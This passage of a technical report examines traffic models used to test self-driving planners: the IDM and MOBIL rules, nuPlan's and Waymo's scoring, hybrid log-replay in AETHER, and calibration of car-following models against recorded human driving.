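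In an invented example, IDM cars use the 2008 chapter's values for a normal driver (T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1.4 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and a desired speed of 120 km/h) and all travel at 20 m/s. Car c is 40 metres behind a truck, and the only car in the left lane is 20 metres behind c. Changing lanes would raise c's acceleration from 0.3 to 1.2 m/s², a gain of 0.9 m/s². The new follower would go from accelerating at 1.2 m/s² to braking at 2.4 m/s², which is within the chapter's safe limit of about 4 m/s². The old follower, 40 metres behind c, would gain 0.7 m/s², so the two followers' combined loss would be 2.9 m/s². With a threshold of 0.1 m/s², c changes lanes only if its driver's politeness factor is below about 0.28.

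The gap that the safety condition requires depends on the new follower's speed relative to c. With the same values and c at 20 m/s, the new follower must be at least 17 metres behind c if it is travelling at the same speed, 41 metres if it is 5 m/s faster, and about 1 metre if it is 5 m/s slower.

MOBIL's lane changes cause no crashes if the car-following model is itself crash-free. The drawback for safety testing is that a planner will rarely meet a car that cuts in dangerously close. MOBIL would forbid the cut-in from the earlier example, where a car merged 10 metres ahead of another at the same speed, because the follower would have to brake at about 13 m/s². MOBIL also uses the IDM to predict the follower's braking, even when the follower is an ego vehicle that runs different software and may respond later.

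Treiber and Kesting deliberately left out the preparation for a lane change. Real drivers speed up or slow down to line up with a gap, and other drivers sometimes open one for them. MOBIL checks only whether a change is safe and worthwhile at that moment. Its incentive condition doesn't account for the car's destination, so a car that has to leave at the next exit needs a further rule.

### nuPlan's two kinds of traffic

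nuPlan has no lane-change rule for its background cars. Its published dataset contains 1,282 hours of driving, from which the developers extracted 73 types of scenario with database queries. They used 14 types to grade their public competition, including the start of a left turn, a lane change and a wait for a crossing pedestrian. A closed-loop run lasts 15 seconds and updates ten times a second, which makes 150 steps. The planner proposes a trajectory, and a controller with a simple vehicle model works out how far the ego vehicle can actually follow it.

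The non-reactive version replays all other road users. In the reactive version, each background vehicle starts at its recorded position, heading and speed. At every step, the program then searches the lane map for a path, finds the leading object, calculates the IDM acceleration and moves the vehicle along the path. Because the route comes from the map, it may differ from the one the real driver took. The recordings include double-parked cars in Boston. A real driver would steer around them, but an IDM car on a fixed centre line would stop behind one and wait.

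The paper does not list the IDM's parameters, but the configuration files in the public code set a desired speed of 10 m/s on a clear road and a standstill gap of 1 metre, compared with 2 metres in the 2000 paper. The smaller gap suits a simulator that starts from recordings because fewer cars will begin closer to the car ahead than the equation allows.

*Towards learning-based planning* describes pedestrians and cyclists as often uncooperative and hard to model, so they follow their recordings even in nuPlan's reactive version, where only vehicles react. If a pedestrian in the recording crossed just after the recorded car had passed, a more cautious ego vehicle may still be on the crossing when the pedestrian walks into it.

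### How nuPlan scores a run

Both closed-loop versions use the same formula. The program takes a weighted average of four measures and multiplies it by four others:

score = (product of the multipliers) × (weighted average of the other measures)

| Measure | Use | Possible values or weight |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | multiplier | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Staying in the drivable area | multiplier | 0 or 1 |
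| Driving in the right direction | multiplier | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Making enough progress | multiplier | 0 or 1 |
| Time-to-collision within bounds | average | weight 5 |
| Progress along the route | average | weight 5 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | average | weight 4 |
| Comfort | average | weight 2 |

Suppose a planner covers 80% of the distance that the human driver covered, keeps a safe time-to-collision and never speeds, but once brakes too sharply for comfort. Its average is (4 + 5 + 4 + 0)/16, or about 0.81. If it also hits one traffic cone, the score halves to 0.41, and if it causes a collision with a car, cyclist or pedestrian, the score is zero. The planner's result in each version is its mean score over all scenarios. The competition's overall score averages the two closed-loop results with an open-loop result.

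The definition of fault matters most under replay. The ego vehicle is at fault if it hits something stationary, hits a road user ahead of it, or collides with a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes. It is not at fault if another vehicle hits it from behind or if it is standing still. The planner is therefore not at fault in the earlier example, where a replayed follower fails to brake, but neither is a planner that brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind. The time-to-collision measure has the same gap, because it covers road users ahead, crossing traffic and, during lane changes or at junctions, road users alongside, but not a car closing in from behind.

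Merges can produce the opposite error. If a replayed car hits an ego vehicle that is changing lanes, the rule assigns fault to the ego vehicle, even where a real driver would have slowed down and let it in.

The progress measure divides the ego vehicle's distance by the recorded driver's, even in reactive traffic. If the IDM cars ahead pull away from a light more slowly than the real ones did, the planner loses points for a delay it did not cause. The paper acknowledges that its measures reward conservative driving, so a planner that only avoids collisions and stays on the road may beat one that drives more like a person. It adds that its own IDM-based planner may have an unfair advantage in the reactive version, where the other cars follow a similar rule.

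### What other simulators offer

Waymax provides log replay and the IDM cars described earlier, which keep to their recorded paths. A nuPlan car and a Waymax car can therefore behave differently in the same scene even with identical IDM parameters. Fu and colleagues let the user assign any model to any road user, so one scene can mix replayed, rule-based and learned agents. Waymax reports collisions, progress and departures from the road or route separately rather than combining them into one score. Route progress can exceed 100% because the ego vehicle may drive further than the recorded one. *V-Max* (2025), a toolkit for training planners in Waymax, adds nuPlan's measures, a check for traffic light violations, and background agents that act against the ego vehicle.

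SUMO builds traffic from road networks and travel demand, without needing recordings of individual cars. Kesting and colleagues identify its car-following rule as the Krauss model, which, like the IDM, is designed to avoid collisions. It is still the default, but users can select the IDM instead. CARLA renders a three-dimensional world for testing cameras and other sensors. Its Traffic Manager module drives the background cars with its own hand-written rules for following, junctions and lane changes. CommonRoad is a collection of planning problems in which other vehicles usually follow fixed trajectories, but connecting it to SUMO can make them reactive.

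Default traffic replays recorded trajectories in one simulator and follows any of several rules in another, so equal collision rates from different simulators do not mean that two planners were tested under the same conditions.

### A recording that can brake

A simulator can also combine the two methods. In the AETHER test system, Li and colleagues let each vehicle follow its recorded path and speed until something blocks it. The IDM then brakes the vehicle, and once the way is clear, the vehicle catches up with its recorded timeline.

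At each step the program compares s, the distance the vehicle has covered along its path, with s_log, the distance it had covered by that moment in the recording. If v_log is its recorded speed, its target speed is

v_target = v_log + 0.5 × (s_log − s)

with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of v_log + 3 m/s. The vehicle accelerates towards this target at no more than 2 m/s² and brakes at no more than 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle or another vehicle is on its path within 60 metres, the program also calculates the IDM acceleration and uses whichever value is lower. The IDM can thus slow the vehicle but never speed it up. If the gap falls below 0.3 metres, the vehicle brakes at 9 m/s².

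For example, suppose the ego vehicle has held up a car, leaving it 10 metres behind its recorded position, and the recorded speed is 12 m/s. Once the way is clear, the car's target speed is 15 m/s. Ignoring the time it takes to accelerate, the car gains 3 metres every second until it is 6 metres behind, then closes the remaining gap more and more slowly. It is within a metre of its recorded position after about five seconds.

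As an exception to the rule, two recorded vehicles ignore each other when both are within a metre of their timelines. Otherwise the IDM would open larger gaps than the real drivers kept, and the traffic would drift from the recording even if the ego vehicle did nothing unusual. The scene therefore stays close to the log while the ego vehicle drives as the recorded car did, which pure IDM traffic can't guarantee.

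The catching up is less natural, because a driver who has lost three seconds behind a slow car does not usually drive up to 11 km/h faster to make up the time. AETHER also has no traffic lights yet, so a delayed car may enter a junction after its light would have turned red.

AETHER also adds new IDM cars when fewer than five moving vehicles are within 40 metres of the ego vehicle. These cars have no recording to return to and choose their lanes at random when the road divides. The combined traffic removed nearly all the simulated collisions in which replayed cars ran into the ego vehicle, but Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether the traffic matches real driving.

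### Why simple rules remain in use

Some simulators that generate their images with neural networks also use the IDM to move traffic. *Controllable Surround-View Video World Model for Long-Horizon Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) presents BoschDreams-7V, which generates video for seven cameras around a car. A separate program moves the vehicles ten times a second, using the IDM and a simple steering model. It then projects the road markings and a box for each vehicle into every camera view, and the network generates a realistic scene from these projections.

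Jiang and colleagues separate motion from appearance because a network that has to work out both tends to make vehicles vanish and lanes bend. Because the positions are fixed beforehand, all seven cameras show the same car in the same place. But a convincing picture is not evidence that the car drives like a person, since its speed may still come from the Intelligent Driver Model, published in 2000. The planner can change its controls only every 0.8 seconds, so at 15 m/s the ego vehicle travels 12 metres between decisions.

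Simulators still use such rules partly because they are fast to compute. The IDM needs a few arithmetic operations per car, and Kesting and colleagues report that it stays approximately stable with time steps up to half the time gap T, or 0.75 seconds for a typical driver. The nuPlan developers tried a neural network built for motion prediction instead. It predicted each vehicle separately, so the trajectories sometimes collided, and they had to limit the number of vehicles to keep the running time acceptable. Learned traffic models have improved since, but the IDM needs no training data and works immediately on a new map. Fu and colleagues included it in Waymax so that users could train a planner without first building a traffic model.

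Because the basic IDM is deterministic, rerunning a scenario with the same planner produces the same traffic, which makes faults easier to find. Any difference after a software change comes from the new software, though the traffic may amplify it. AETHER uses a fixed random seed for each scene, so its random choices are repeatable too.

The parameters are also easy to interpret. An engineer who wants a more aggressive driver can shorten the time gap, whereas a neural network has no such setting unless its designers build one in. The 2008 chapter gives values for four kinds of driver, shown here with the settings of the simulators AETHER and highway-env. Highway-env is a small simulator from the Farama Foundation that pairs the IDM with MOBIL.

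| Driver or simulator | Time gap T | Standstill gap s₀ | Acceleration a | Comfortable braking b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.5 s | 2 m | 1.4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Timid | 1.8 s | 4 m | 1.0 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 1.0 s | 1 m | 2.0 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Truck | 2.0 s | 4 m | 0.7 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| AETHER | 1.2 s | 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| highway-env | 1.5 s | 10 m | 3.0 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

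The driver model in openPASS, a simulator from the Eclipse Foundation, uses the normal driver's time gap, standstill gap and acceleration by default. But in highway-env, a car stops 10 metres behind the one in front, which leaves enough room for another car. Kesting and colleagues suggest varying each driver's values at random by about 20%, so that the cars are not all identical. Even so, Rahmani and colleagues find that it is hard to reproduce the full range of individual behaviour in real traffic with rules such as the IDM and MOBIL.

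## How well the model matches recorded human driving

To compare the IDM fairly with a real driver, researchers first calibrate it by searching for the time gap, maximum acceleration and other parameter values that bring a simulated car closest to the recorded one. The remaining error shows how much of the driver's behaviour the equation misses.

### Fitting a simulated follower to a real one

Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, use a recording of two cars, one behind the other. The simulated follower starts at the recorded gap and speed, and the leader repeats its recorded motion throughout. At each step the IDM calculates the follower's acceleration, and the program compares the simulated gap with the recorded one. One of their error measures is

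error = √(mean of [(simulated gap − recorded gap) / recorded gap]²)

A search program tries many sets of parameters and keeps the one with the smallest error. If the recorded gap is 20 metres, a 20% error means the simulated car is typically about 4 metres too close or too far back.

Kesting and Treiber fit the gap rather than the speed because speed errors accumulate in the gap. A simulated car that drives 0.5 m/s too slowly for 20 seconds ends up 10 metres too far back. If the gap stays right, the average speed must be about right too.

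Another method skips the simulation and compares the IDM's acceleration with the driver's at each recorded instant. Treiber and Kesting (2014), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, tried both methods on the same 300-second recording. The instant-by-instant comparison gave a maximum acceleration of 0.51 m/s² for the IDM, which they consider unrealistically low, while fitting the simulated gaps to the recorded ones gave 1.46 m/s².

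Measurement noise is part of the problem. Treiber and Kesting calculated the driver's acceleration from small differences between successive recorded speeds, which magnifies every measurement error. The method also evaluates each instant separately, so mistakes don't build up, as in an open-loop test of a planner. A car that ignored the vehicle ahead and never accelerated or braked would still fit the data reasonably well, although it might crash in a simulation.

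However, a good fit to the gaps does not guarantee realistic acceleration. Schrader, Karnik and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using SUMO-in-the-loop*, found that another car-following model, Wiedemann 99, accelerated unrealistically when the calibration left acceleration out. They follow a recommendation by Punzo and others to add up the errors in gap, speed and acceleration over the whole simulated drive if the acceleration data are clean.

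Zhou and colleagues cite a 2015 sensitivity analysis by Punzo and others in which the time gap T explained most of the variation in the model's performance. In the same analysis, the leader's trajectory mattered more than the parameters. Much of a good fit therefore comes from the leader's motion, which calibration copies from the recording. In a full simulation, the leader is often another IDM car, so its errors pass to the car behind.

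### Results from city streets and freeways

Kesting and Treiber calibrated the IDM to recordings of three drivers, made in 1995 by a car with a radar sensor during the afternoon rush hour in Stuttgart. Each recording lasted four to seven minutes and included stops at traffic lights. The calibrated model's gap errors ranged from 11% to 29%, depending on the driver and the error measure.

They then tested each driver's fitted parameters on the other two recordings. On a measure that balances errors at small and large gaps, the errors were 13% to 26% for the driver the parameters were fitted to and 27% to 41% for the others. A simulator that gives every car the same published values is more like the second case, because those values were not fitted to the drivers it is meant to represent.

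Giving each car its own parameters would help account for differences between drivers, but one person's driving also varies. The third driver stopped at three red lights, leaving gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 metres. The IDM uses a single standstill gap, and even the best value, about 1.46 metres, leaves an error of about 8% at these stops. Kesting and Treiber conclude that such variation accounts for a large part of the total error.

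Other car-following models have errors of similar size. According to Treiber and Kesting's 2014 study, most researchers cannot reduce the error much below about 20%, whichever model they use. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison in which the older Gipps model reproduced gaps slightly better than the IDM, while the IDM was more balanced across gap, speed and acceleration. They also cite research that found the IDM effective for Chinese drivers on Shanghai highways. The IDM is therefore a reasonable choice among simple models.

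Schrader and colleagues had a much larger sample. Six radars tracked 73,084 vehicles in about a day on a 1.5-kilometre stretch of road with traffic signals in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. They selected 2,397 pairs in which one car followed another for more than ten seconds and both braked and accelerated noticeably. They calibrated the models inside SUMO because its code modifies the published versions. With default settings, SUMO's cars tended to follow at shorter time intervals than the real drivers, and calibration reduced the difference. The default IDM still came closest to the observed accelerations, so a model can speed up and slow down much as people do while following too closely.

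The US Federal Highway Administration has collected newer recordings, called Third Generation Simulation (TGSIM). In a poster the agency published in 2026, *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Beigi, Li and colleagues fitted the IDM to 59 vehicles of each of three types on freeways around Chicago and Washington. The poster reports the error without a unit, and a lower value means a closer fit.

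| Vehicle type | Error | Time gap T | Acceleration a | Comfortable braking b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cars | 3.12 | 1.53 s | 1.50 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |
| Small vehicles with human drivers | 3.39 | 1.46 s | 1.45 m/s² | 1.65 m/s² |
| Large vehicles with human drivers | 5.49 | 1.87 s | 1.44 m/s² | 1.30 m/s² |

Beigi and colleagues conclude that the IDM suits automated vehicles better than human drivers, which is consistent with the earlier point that the equation resembles adaptive cruise control. However, the model's error is only about 8% lower for automated cars than for small human-driven ones, a slight difference for samples of 59. The model fits large vehicles clearly worse.

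### A line of 25 cars

All these studies look at one car following another. In *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014), Jiang, Hu and colleagues instead tested how a disturbance spreads through a long line of cars. In January 2013 they put 25 cars with precise satellite positioning on a 3.2-kilometre stretch of suburban road in Hefei, China. The first driver held a set speed as steadily as possible, and the other 24 drove normally but could not overtake.

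The drivers did not keep a fixed distance. In one run the second car followed the leader at a nearly constant 25 km/h and for a while stayed about 15 metres behind. The distance then grew to more than 30 metres, although neither car's speed had changed much. At about 41 km/h the distance varied between 15 and 40 metres. An IDM car behind such a steady leader would settle at a constant distance.

Small variations in speed also grew along the line. At most of the leader's speeds, cars near the back sped up and slowed down by more than 20 km/h. When the leader drove at about 15 km/h, some of them occasionally stopped. Jiang and colleagues measured how much each car's speed varied, using the standard deviation. It rose steeply over the first few cars and then more slowly, forming a concave curve. At the leader's lowest speed, it rose almost in a straight line.

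They then simulated the line with the IDM, using the parameters from 2000 apart from a lower desired speed. The simulated fluctuations grew slowly at first and then faster and faster, in a convex curve. Three other traditional models also produced convex curves.

Later studies support the main finding. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) describes a second experiment in which drivers were told to follow closely. They accelerated and braked much more, but the fluctuations again grew concavely, and the growth pattern did not differ significantly between the two experiments. Zhou and colleagues report the same result from experiments with 51 cars in Hefei.

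Evidence from ordinary roads is weaker. *Empirical analysis and simulation of the evolution concavity of traffic oscillations* (2015) compares the experiment with nine examples from NGSIM, an American collection of vehicle trajectories. The lead cars in the NGSIM data were already fluctuating, so the researchers shifted that data along the line of cars until it matched the experiment, which makes agreement easier to find. The paper also notes that some drivers in the experiment left more space than they would on a multi-lane road, which slows the growth of the fluctuations.

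### What the shape of the curve reveals

A simplified calculation shows why the shape matters. Let σₙ be the standard deviation of the n-th follower's speed. Suppose each driver passes on the fluctuations of the car ahead, multiplied by a factor g, and adds some independent variation with variance q:

σₙ² = g²σₙ₋₁² + q

If drivers overreact to the car ahead (g > 1) but add no variation of their own (q = 0), the fluctuation grows exponentially from car to car, giving a convex curve. Deterministic models such as the IDM produce traffic waves this way. If drivers pass fluctuations on unchanged (g = 1) but add variation of their own, the fluctuation behind a perfectly steady leader is σₙ = √(nq), giving a concave curve. The 24th follower then fluctuates about 4.9 times as much as the first, and the sixth fluctuates half as much as the 24th.

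The concave growth therefore suggests that much of the variation starts with individual drivers and is not just an amplified response to the car ahead. A test in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) supports this. Seven automated cars drove in a line at 20 and 30 km/h, and their speed fluctuations were very small and barely grew from car to car. The length of the whole line had a standard deviation of about 0.8 metres, whereas a single human driver in Hefei let the distance ahead change by more than 15 metres. Seven cars are too few to show what would happen in a line of 25.

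### Adding randomness to the IDM

Jiang and colleagues proposed giving each driver a preferred time gap, T, that takes a random value between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds and changes about every seven seconds on average, while the other parameters stay the same. The simulated fluctuations then grew concavely and closely matched the measured values. *Improved 2D Intelligent Driver Model simulating synchronized flow and evolution concavity* (2016) refines this idea and reports growth similar to that in the experiment for leader speeds from 7 to 50 km/h.

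The model does not match every detail of the recorded driving. With time gaps of 0.5 to 1.9 seconds, cars travelling at 25 km/h would settle about 10 to 20 metres apart, measured between front bumpers. The driver who drifted back more than 30 metres is well outside that range.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that their results contradict traditional traffic theory, in which drivers have one preferred gap for each speed. Treiber and Kesting (2017), in *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity*, replied that the IDM can keep its single preferred gap if the modeller adds enough noise. They first confirmed that the IDM fits poorly without noise in the followers. The best fit required a maximum acceleration of just 0.5 m/s², which makes traffic unrealistically unstable, and even then the growth was convex.

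They then added a random disturbance to each car's acceleration. Its strength was 0.32 m²/s³, so after one second a car's speed typically differs by about 0.57 m/s (√0.32) from what the equation alone would give. With the disturbance, the growth became concave and nearly matched the experiment, although the first few cars fluctuated too much.

Jiang and colleagues had also included noise in their IDM simulation, with random accelerations between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s². If the program drew a new value every tenth of a second, the noise would typically change the speed by about 0.04 m/s after one second, roughly a fifteenth of the effect that Treiber and Kesting needed. The earlier simulation therefore shows only that the IDM fails with weak noise.

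Treiber and Kesting's other remedy represents drivers who do not adjust the pedals continuously. A simulated driver holds the same acceleration until the value from the IDM has changed by more than a random threshold of up to 1.2 m/s², then switches to the new value. These switches, called action points, occurred between 1 and 20 seconds apart in the simulation, as in observations of real drivers, and the results fitted slightly better than those with noise.

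Both remedies worked best when the line of cars was close to the boundary between stable and unstable, where g in the simplified calculation is about 1. Treiber and Kesting conclude that randomness alone does not produce realistic traffic waves at normal car speeds, though it was enough for bicycles on a small ring. Treiber and Kesting got similar results with other car-following models, so the kind of randomness matters more than the choice of model.

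Three mechanisms can produce the same concave curve, so researchers cannot tell from the curve which one operates in real drivers. The choice of mechanism could still matter in a driving test. With a varying time gap, the car behind the ego vehicle sometimes follows with a gap of half a second, while with action points it may respond late to a small change. Neither mechanism represents a driver who looks away from the road for three seconds, and a good match with the platoon data does not show how often drivers do this.

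### One situation, several actions

The original IDM is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same action. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025) point out in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* that a human driver who comes up behind a slower car may brake gently, hold the same speed for a moment, or accelerate to change lanes. The choice depends partly on the driver's intention, which is not one of the model's inputs.

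Calibrating the IDM with a single set of parameters averages the different actions drivers take in similar situations, and the average may be something no driver does. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the IDM several sets of parameters, one for each driving style, and let the simulated driver switch between them at random. The probability of a switch depends on the current style and the kind of traffic, such as dense traffic or a queue that is starting to clear. The program infers both the style and the kind of traffic from the recording.

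The test used 100 pairs of cars from HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways. In each pair, one car followed the other for more than 50 seconds, mostly in congestion, at an average speed of about 21 km/h. The table below applies the fitted parameters to one invented situation, in which a car travels at 10 m/s, 15 metres behind another at the same speed. It uses the usual IDM exponent of 4.

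| Driving style | Time gap T | Resulting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Congested cruising | 3.09 s | −0.50 m/s² |
| Cautious following | 1.60 s | −0.11 m/s² |
| Steady following | 0.90 s | +0.16 m/s² |
| High-speed seeking | 0.71 s | +0.43 m/s² |
| Aggressive following | 0.44 s | +0.77 m/s² |
| One average set of parameters | 0.86 s | +0.06 m/s² |

The average driver hardly changes speed, while the others range from gentle braking to clear acceleration. A planner merging in front of this car would always get the same mild response from the average driver, but in real traffic some drivers would close the gap.

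With one set of parameters, the typical difference between the model's acceleration and the real one was 0.40 m/s². With five sets, it was between 0.08 and 0.33 m/s², depending on the driving style. The five-set figures overstate how well the model could predict a driver, because the program assigns a style to each moment after processing the whole recording, including the acceleration at that moment. In a simulation, the model has to switch between styles at random.

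Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model also simplifies the remaining error by treating it as independent from one instant to the next, although earlier research found that these errors persist for a while. A real driver who is too close to the car ahead will probably still be too close a second later. Independent errors largely cancel out over several seconds, so they can make long runs look steadier than real driving.

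### Variants for merging

The IDM has no term for lining up with a gap in the next lane before a lane change. One driver in Treiber and Kesting's 2014 study sped up and closed in on the car ahead, apparently to prepare for a lane change about ten seconds later. Fitting the IDM to that part of the drive would have given a negative value for the time gap parameter.

*Gap Approaching Intelligent Driver Model for Interactive Simulation of Merging Scenarios*, by Fischer, Bührle and Stiller, adapts the equation for such manoeuvres. When a car is preparing to merge behind another that is still beside it, the distance between them along the road is zero or negative. Earlier variants that considered cars in both lanes replaced that distance with a tiny positive number. This made the merging car brake as hard as possible until the other car had passed, whereas a person would usually just lift off the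 accelerator.

The GAP-IDM model places an imaginary car at a comfortable distance ahead of the merging car, travelling at the same speed. Over a set time, eight seconds in one example, the imaginary car moves until it coincides with the real car at the front of the gap. The merging car follows the imaginary car and so falls back smoothly. The model also has a term for the car at the rear of the gap. This term can raise the merging car's speed above its desired speed, as when a driver speeds up to join faster traffic. The model still requires a separate program to choose the gap and to steer.

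GAP-IDM removes an obvious fault, as Fischer and colleagues demonstrate in two lane changes, one optional and one forced by the end of a lane. To show that simulated merges resemble human ones, researchers would also have to compare which gaps simulated and human drivers accept and how the cars behind them respond.

### Braking and reactions that the data leave open

Calibration can set a parameter only if the recording contains situations where that parameter matters. Treiber and Kesting (2014) sorted two of the Stuttgart recordings by situation. Ordinary following took up 72% of one and 65% of the other, while approaching a slower or stopped car from a distance took up 2% and 3%. One recording had no driving on an open road, so any high desired speed fit equally well, and the best fit was about 1,000 km/h.

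The same uncertainty affects braking, with more serious consequences for a safety test. Kesting and Treiber's fit gave a comfortable deceleration of 3.2 m/s² for the first Stuttgart driver, with a gap error of 21%, and 0.63 m/s² for the third, with a gap error of 13%. If each simulated driver is travelling at 15 m/s and suddenly finds a stationary car 40 metres ahead, steady braking at 2.8 m/s² is enough to stop in time. With the first driver's parameters, the IDM brakes at about 3.2 m/s². The third driver's parameters fitted normal driving better, but in this emergency they produce braking of about 17 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve.

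Reaction time is just as hard to estimate from such data. Kesting and Treiber added a delay to the IDM and found that it made almost no difference to the error as long as it was well below the driver's time gap. Longer delays caused the simulated cars to crash. Kesting and Treiber suggest that real drivers make up for their reaction time by anticipating what will happen. Fitting the model to ordinary following therefore cannot show whether a driver responds instantly or after half a second, even though that difference can decide whether an emergency ends in a collision.

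Schrader and colleagues selected pairs of cars in which one was clearly following the other, and the platoon experiments banned overtaking. Both therefore tested only how well the model predicts a car following the one directly ahead. A low error in these tests is not evidence that the model would give way correctly at a junction, and a larger sample of the same kind of driving would not change that.

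## What realism scores say about rules and recordings

Car-following studies compare one simulated driver with one real driver. To judge a whole scene, including junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, many researchers use the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted traffic models that give way more readily than log replay but less readily than the IDM.

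### How the challenge scores traffic

Each entrant receives one second of recorded motion for up to 128 road users, plus the map and the traffic lights. The entrant's model must then generate 32 continuations of the scene, which may differ from one another. Each continuation lasts eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. The 2023 test used about 44,500 scenes, and Waymo keeps the recordings of what happened next secret.

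Only one real future exists for each scene, and a score based on distance from it would penalise reasonable alternatives, as in an open-loop test. The challenge instead measures how probable the recorded behaviour was according to the 32 simulated futures. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the page with the current rules, lists ten features in three groups:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate.
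- **Interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest road user and time-to-collision.
- **Map use:** leaving the road, distance to the road edge and running a red light.

For each road user and feature, the program sorts the simulated values into bins and works out what share p fell into each one. It then looks up the bin that holds the recorded value at each moment and averages the logarithms:

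feature score = exp(average over time of ln p)

The collision and road departure features each take one value per run, yes or no. If the recorded car did not collide, its collision score is roughly the share of the 32 futures in which the simulated car did not collide either. The overall realism score is a weighted average of the feature scores. Cornelisse notes in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and road departures each carry 25% of the weight, while the four motion features together carry 20%.

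### Why identical futures can cost points

Suppose a real car drove at 10–11 m/s for six of the eight seconds and at 9–10 m/s for the other two. The 32 simulated futures contain 32 × 80 = 2,560 speed values. The program adds 0.1 to the count in every bin so that no probability is zero. With ten bins, this raises the total to 2,561.

| Simulated traffic | 9–10 m/s | 10–11 m/s | 11–12 m/s | Speed score |
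|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same steady speed in all 32 futures | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Speeds that vary between futures | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.46 |
| The recording itself, repeated 32 times | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.57 |

The steady car matches the recording three quarters of the time. But for the other two seconds, the recorded speed is in a bin that the steady car never visited, which has a probability of 0.1/2,561, or about 0.00004. The car's score is 0.00004 to the power of a quarter, or about 0.08. The varied traffic matches the recording less often, but it never gives the recorded speed a probability near zero.

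A deterministic agent scores higher than varied traffic if its single prediction is right. If the real car had stayed at 10–11 m/s throughout, the steady car would have scored almost 1 and the varied traffic only 0.6. The basic IDM adjusts its speed to traffic, but it produces the same sequence in all 32 futures, so the speed of a real driver with a slightly different style can fall outside its bins for seconds at a time.

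The 2023 results show the same effect. Montali and colleagues tested Wayformer, a neural network that replanned ten times a second. It scored 0.338 when it repeated its most likely future 32 times and 0.421 when it chose among several. Adding random noise to cars that kept their speed and heading also raised their score, from 0.287 to 0.324. Part of a higher score can therefore come from variety unrelated to better driving.

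### The IDM and SMART compared

In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) compare the IDM with SMART, a learned agent that came first in the 2024 challenge. SMART builds each path from a set of 1,024 half-second movements and predicts the next one from the scene so far, much as a language model predicts the next word.

| Measure | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Overall realism | 0.62 | 0.76 |
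| Motion | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Interaction | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Map use | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Average distance from the recording over 8 seconds | 9.6 m | 0.75 m |

In the table, IDM cars score about the same as SMART's for how realistically they speed up, slow down and turn, but lower for how they interact and much lower for how they use the road. However, the figures come from different sources, and the two sets of realism scores come from different competitions.

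Hagedorn and colleagues took the distances from the nuPlan dataset. They base the IDM's 9.6 metres on *Large trajectory models are scalable motion predictors and planners* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Since that work is about prediction and planning, the figure may describe an IDM planner driving the ego vehicle rather than IDM traffic. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean unrealistic driving. A car that sets off one second late and then drives at 10 m/s stays 10 metres behind its recorded position, even if the delay is normal.

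They cite published results on Waymo's data for the realism scores, including *UniTSG* by Xu, Guo and colleagues. *UniTSG* lists an entry called OffReg-IDM that scored 0.6185 overall, 0.4815 for motion, 0.7197 for interaction and 0.5668 for map use. These scores match the IDM column almost exactly, but OffReg-IDM competed in Waymo's 2025 Scenario Generation Challenge, while SMART's scores come from the 2024 Sim Agents Challenge.

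According to Waymo's *Scenario Generation*, entrants receive one second of the ego vehicle's motion and the number of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and must invent the starting position, size and movements of every other road user. The scoring program for this task scores all road users in a scene together, whereas the Sim Agents program builds a separate histogram for each one. A low map score on Scenario Generation may mean that the entrant's program put parked cars in the wrong places, which has nothing to do with the IDM.

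SMART's score also comes from a different version of the model than the one Hagedorn and colleagues used to test planners. The challenge uses 32 sampled futures, but their planner tests always used the most probable next movement, which makes the traffic deterministic.

### SHRED, a rule-based entry

*SHRED*, by Fauth, Nguyen and colleagues, evidently describes the OffReg-IDM entry. Their method places road users at random, subject to a few rules. Cars and cyclists on the road follow lane centre lines at speeds set by the IDM from Waymax, and everyone off the road stands still. The only learned part is a small neural network that estimates how many road users are off the road.

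SHRED, which came third in the competition, scored 0.624 on 430 validation scenes, where the recording scored 0.692. In *Simformer*, Wang, Xu and colleagues report scores of 0.6623 for their winning neural network, 0.6604 for UniTSG in second place and 0.6030 for the entry in fourth.

Fauth and colleagues also scored several kinds of traffic that had access to the recordings. The table gives the overall scores they reported, along with group scores calculated for this report from their results for each feature and the official weights.

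| Traffic | Overall | Motion | Interaction | Map use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRED | 0.624 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| One average distribution, used for every scene | 0.633 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| IDM cars on recorded paths, stopping at red lights | 0.663 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| The recording itself | 0.692 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

On this task, even the recording scores 0.64 for map use and 0.69 overall, lower than SMART's 0.86 and 0.76 on the other task, so the gap of 0.14 between the IDM and SMART does not measure how much more realistic SMART is. Most of the IDM's apparent weakness in map use disappears when its cars start in the right places and follow the right paths.

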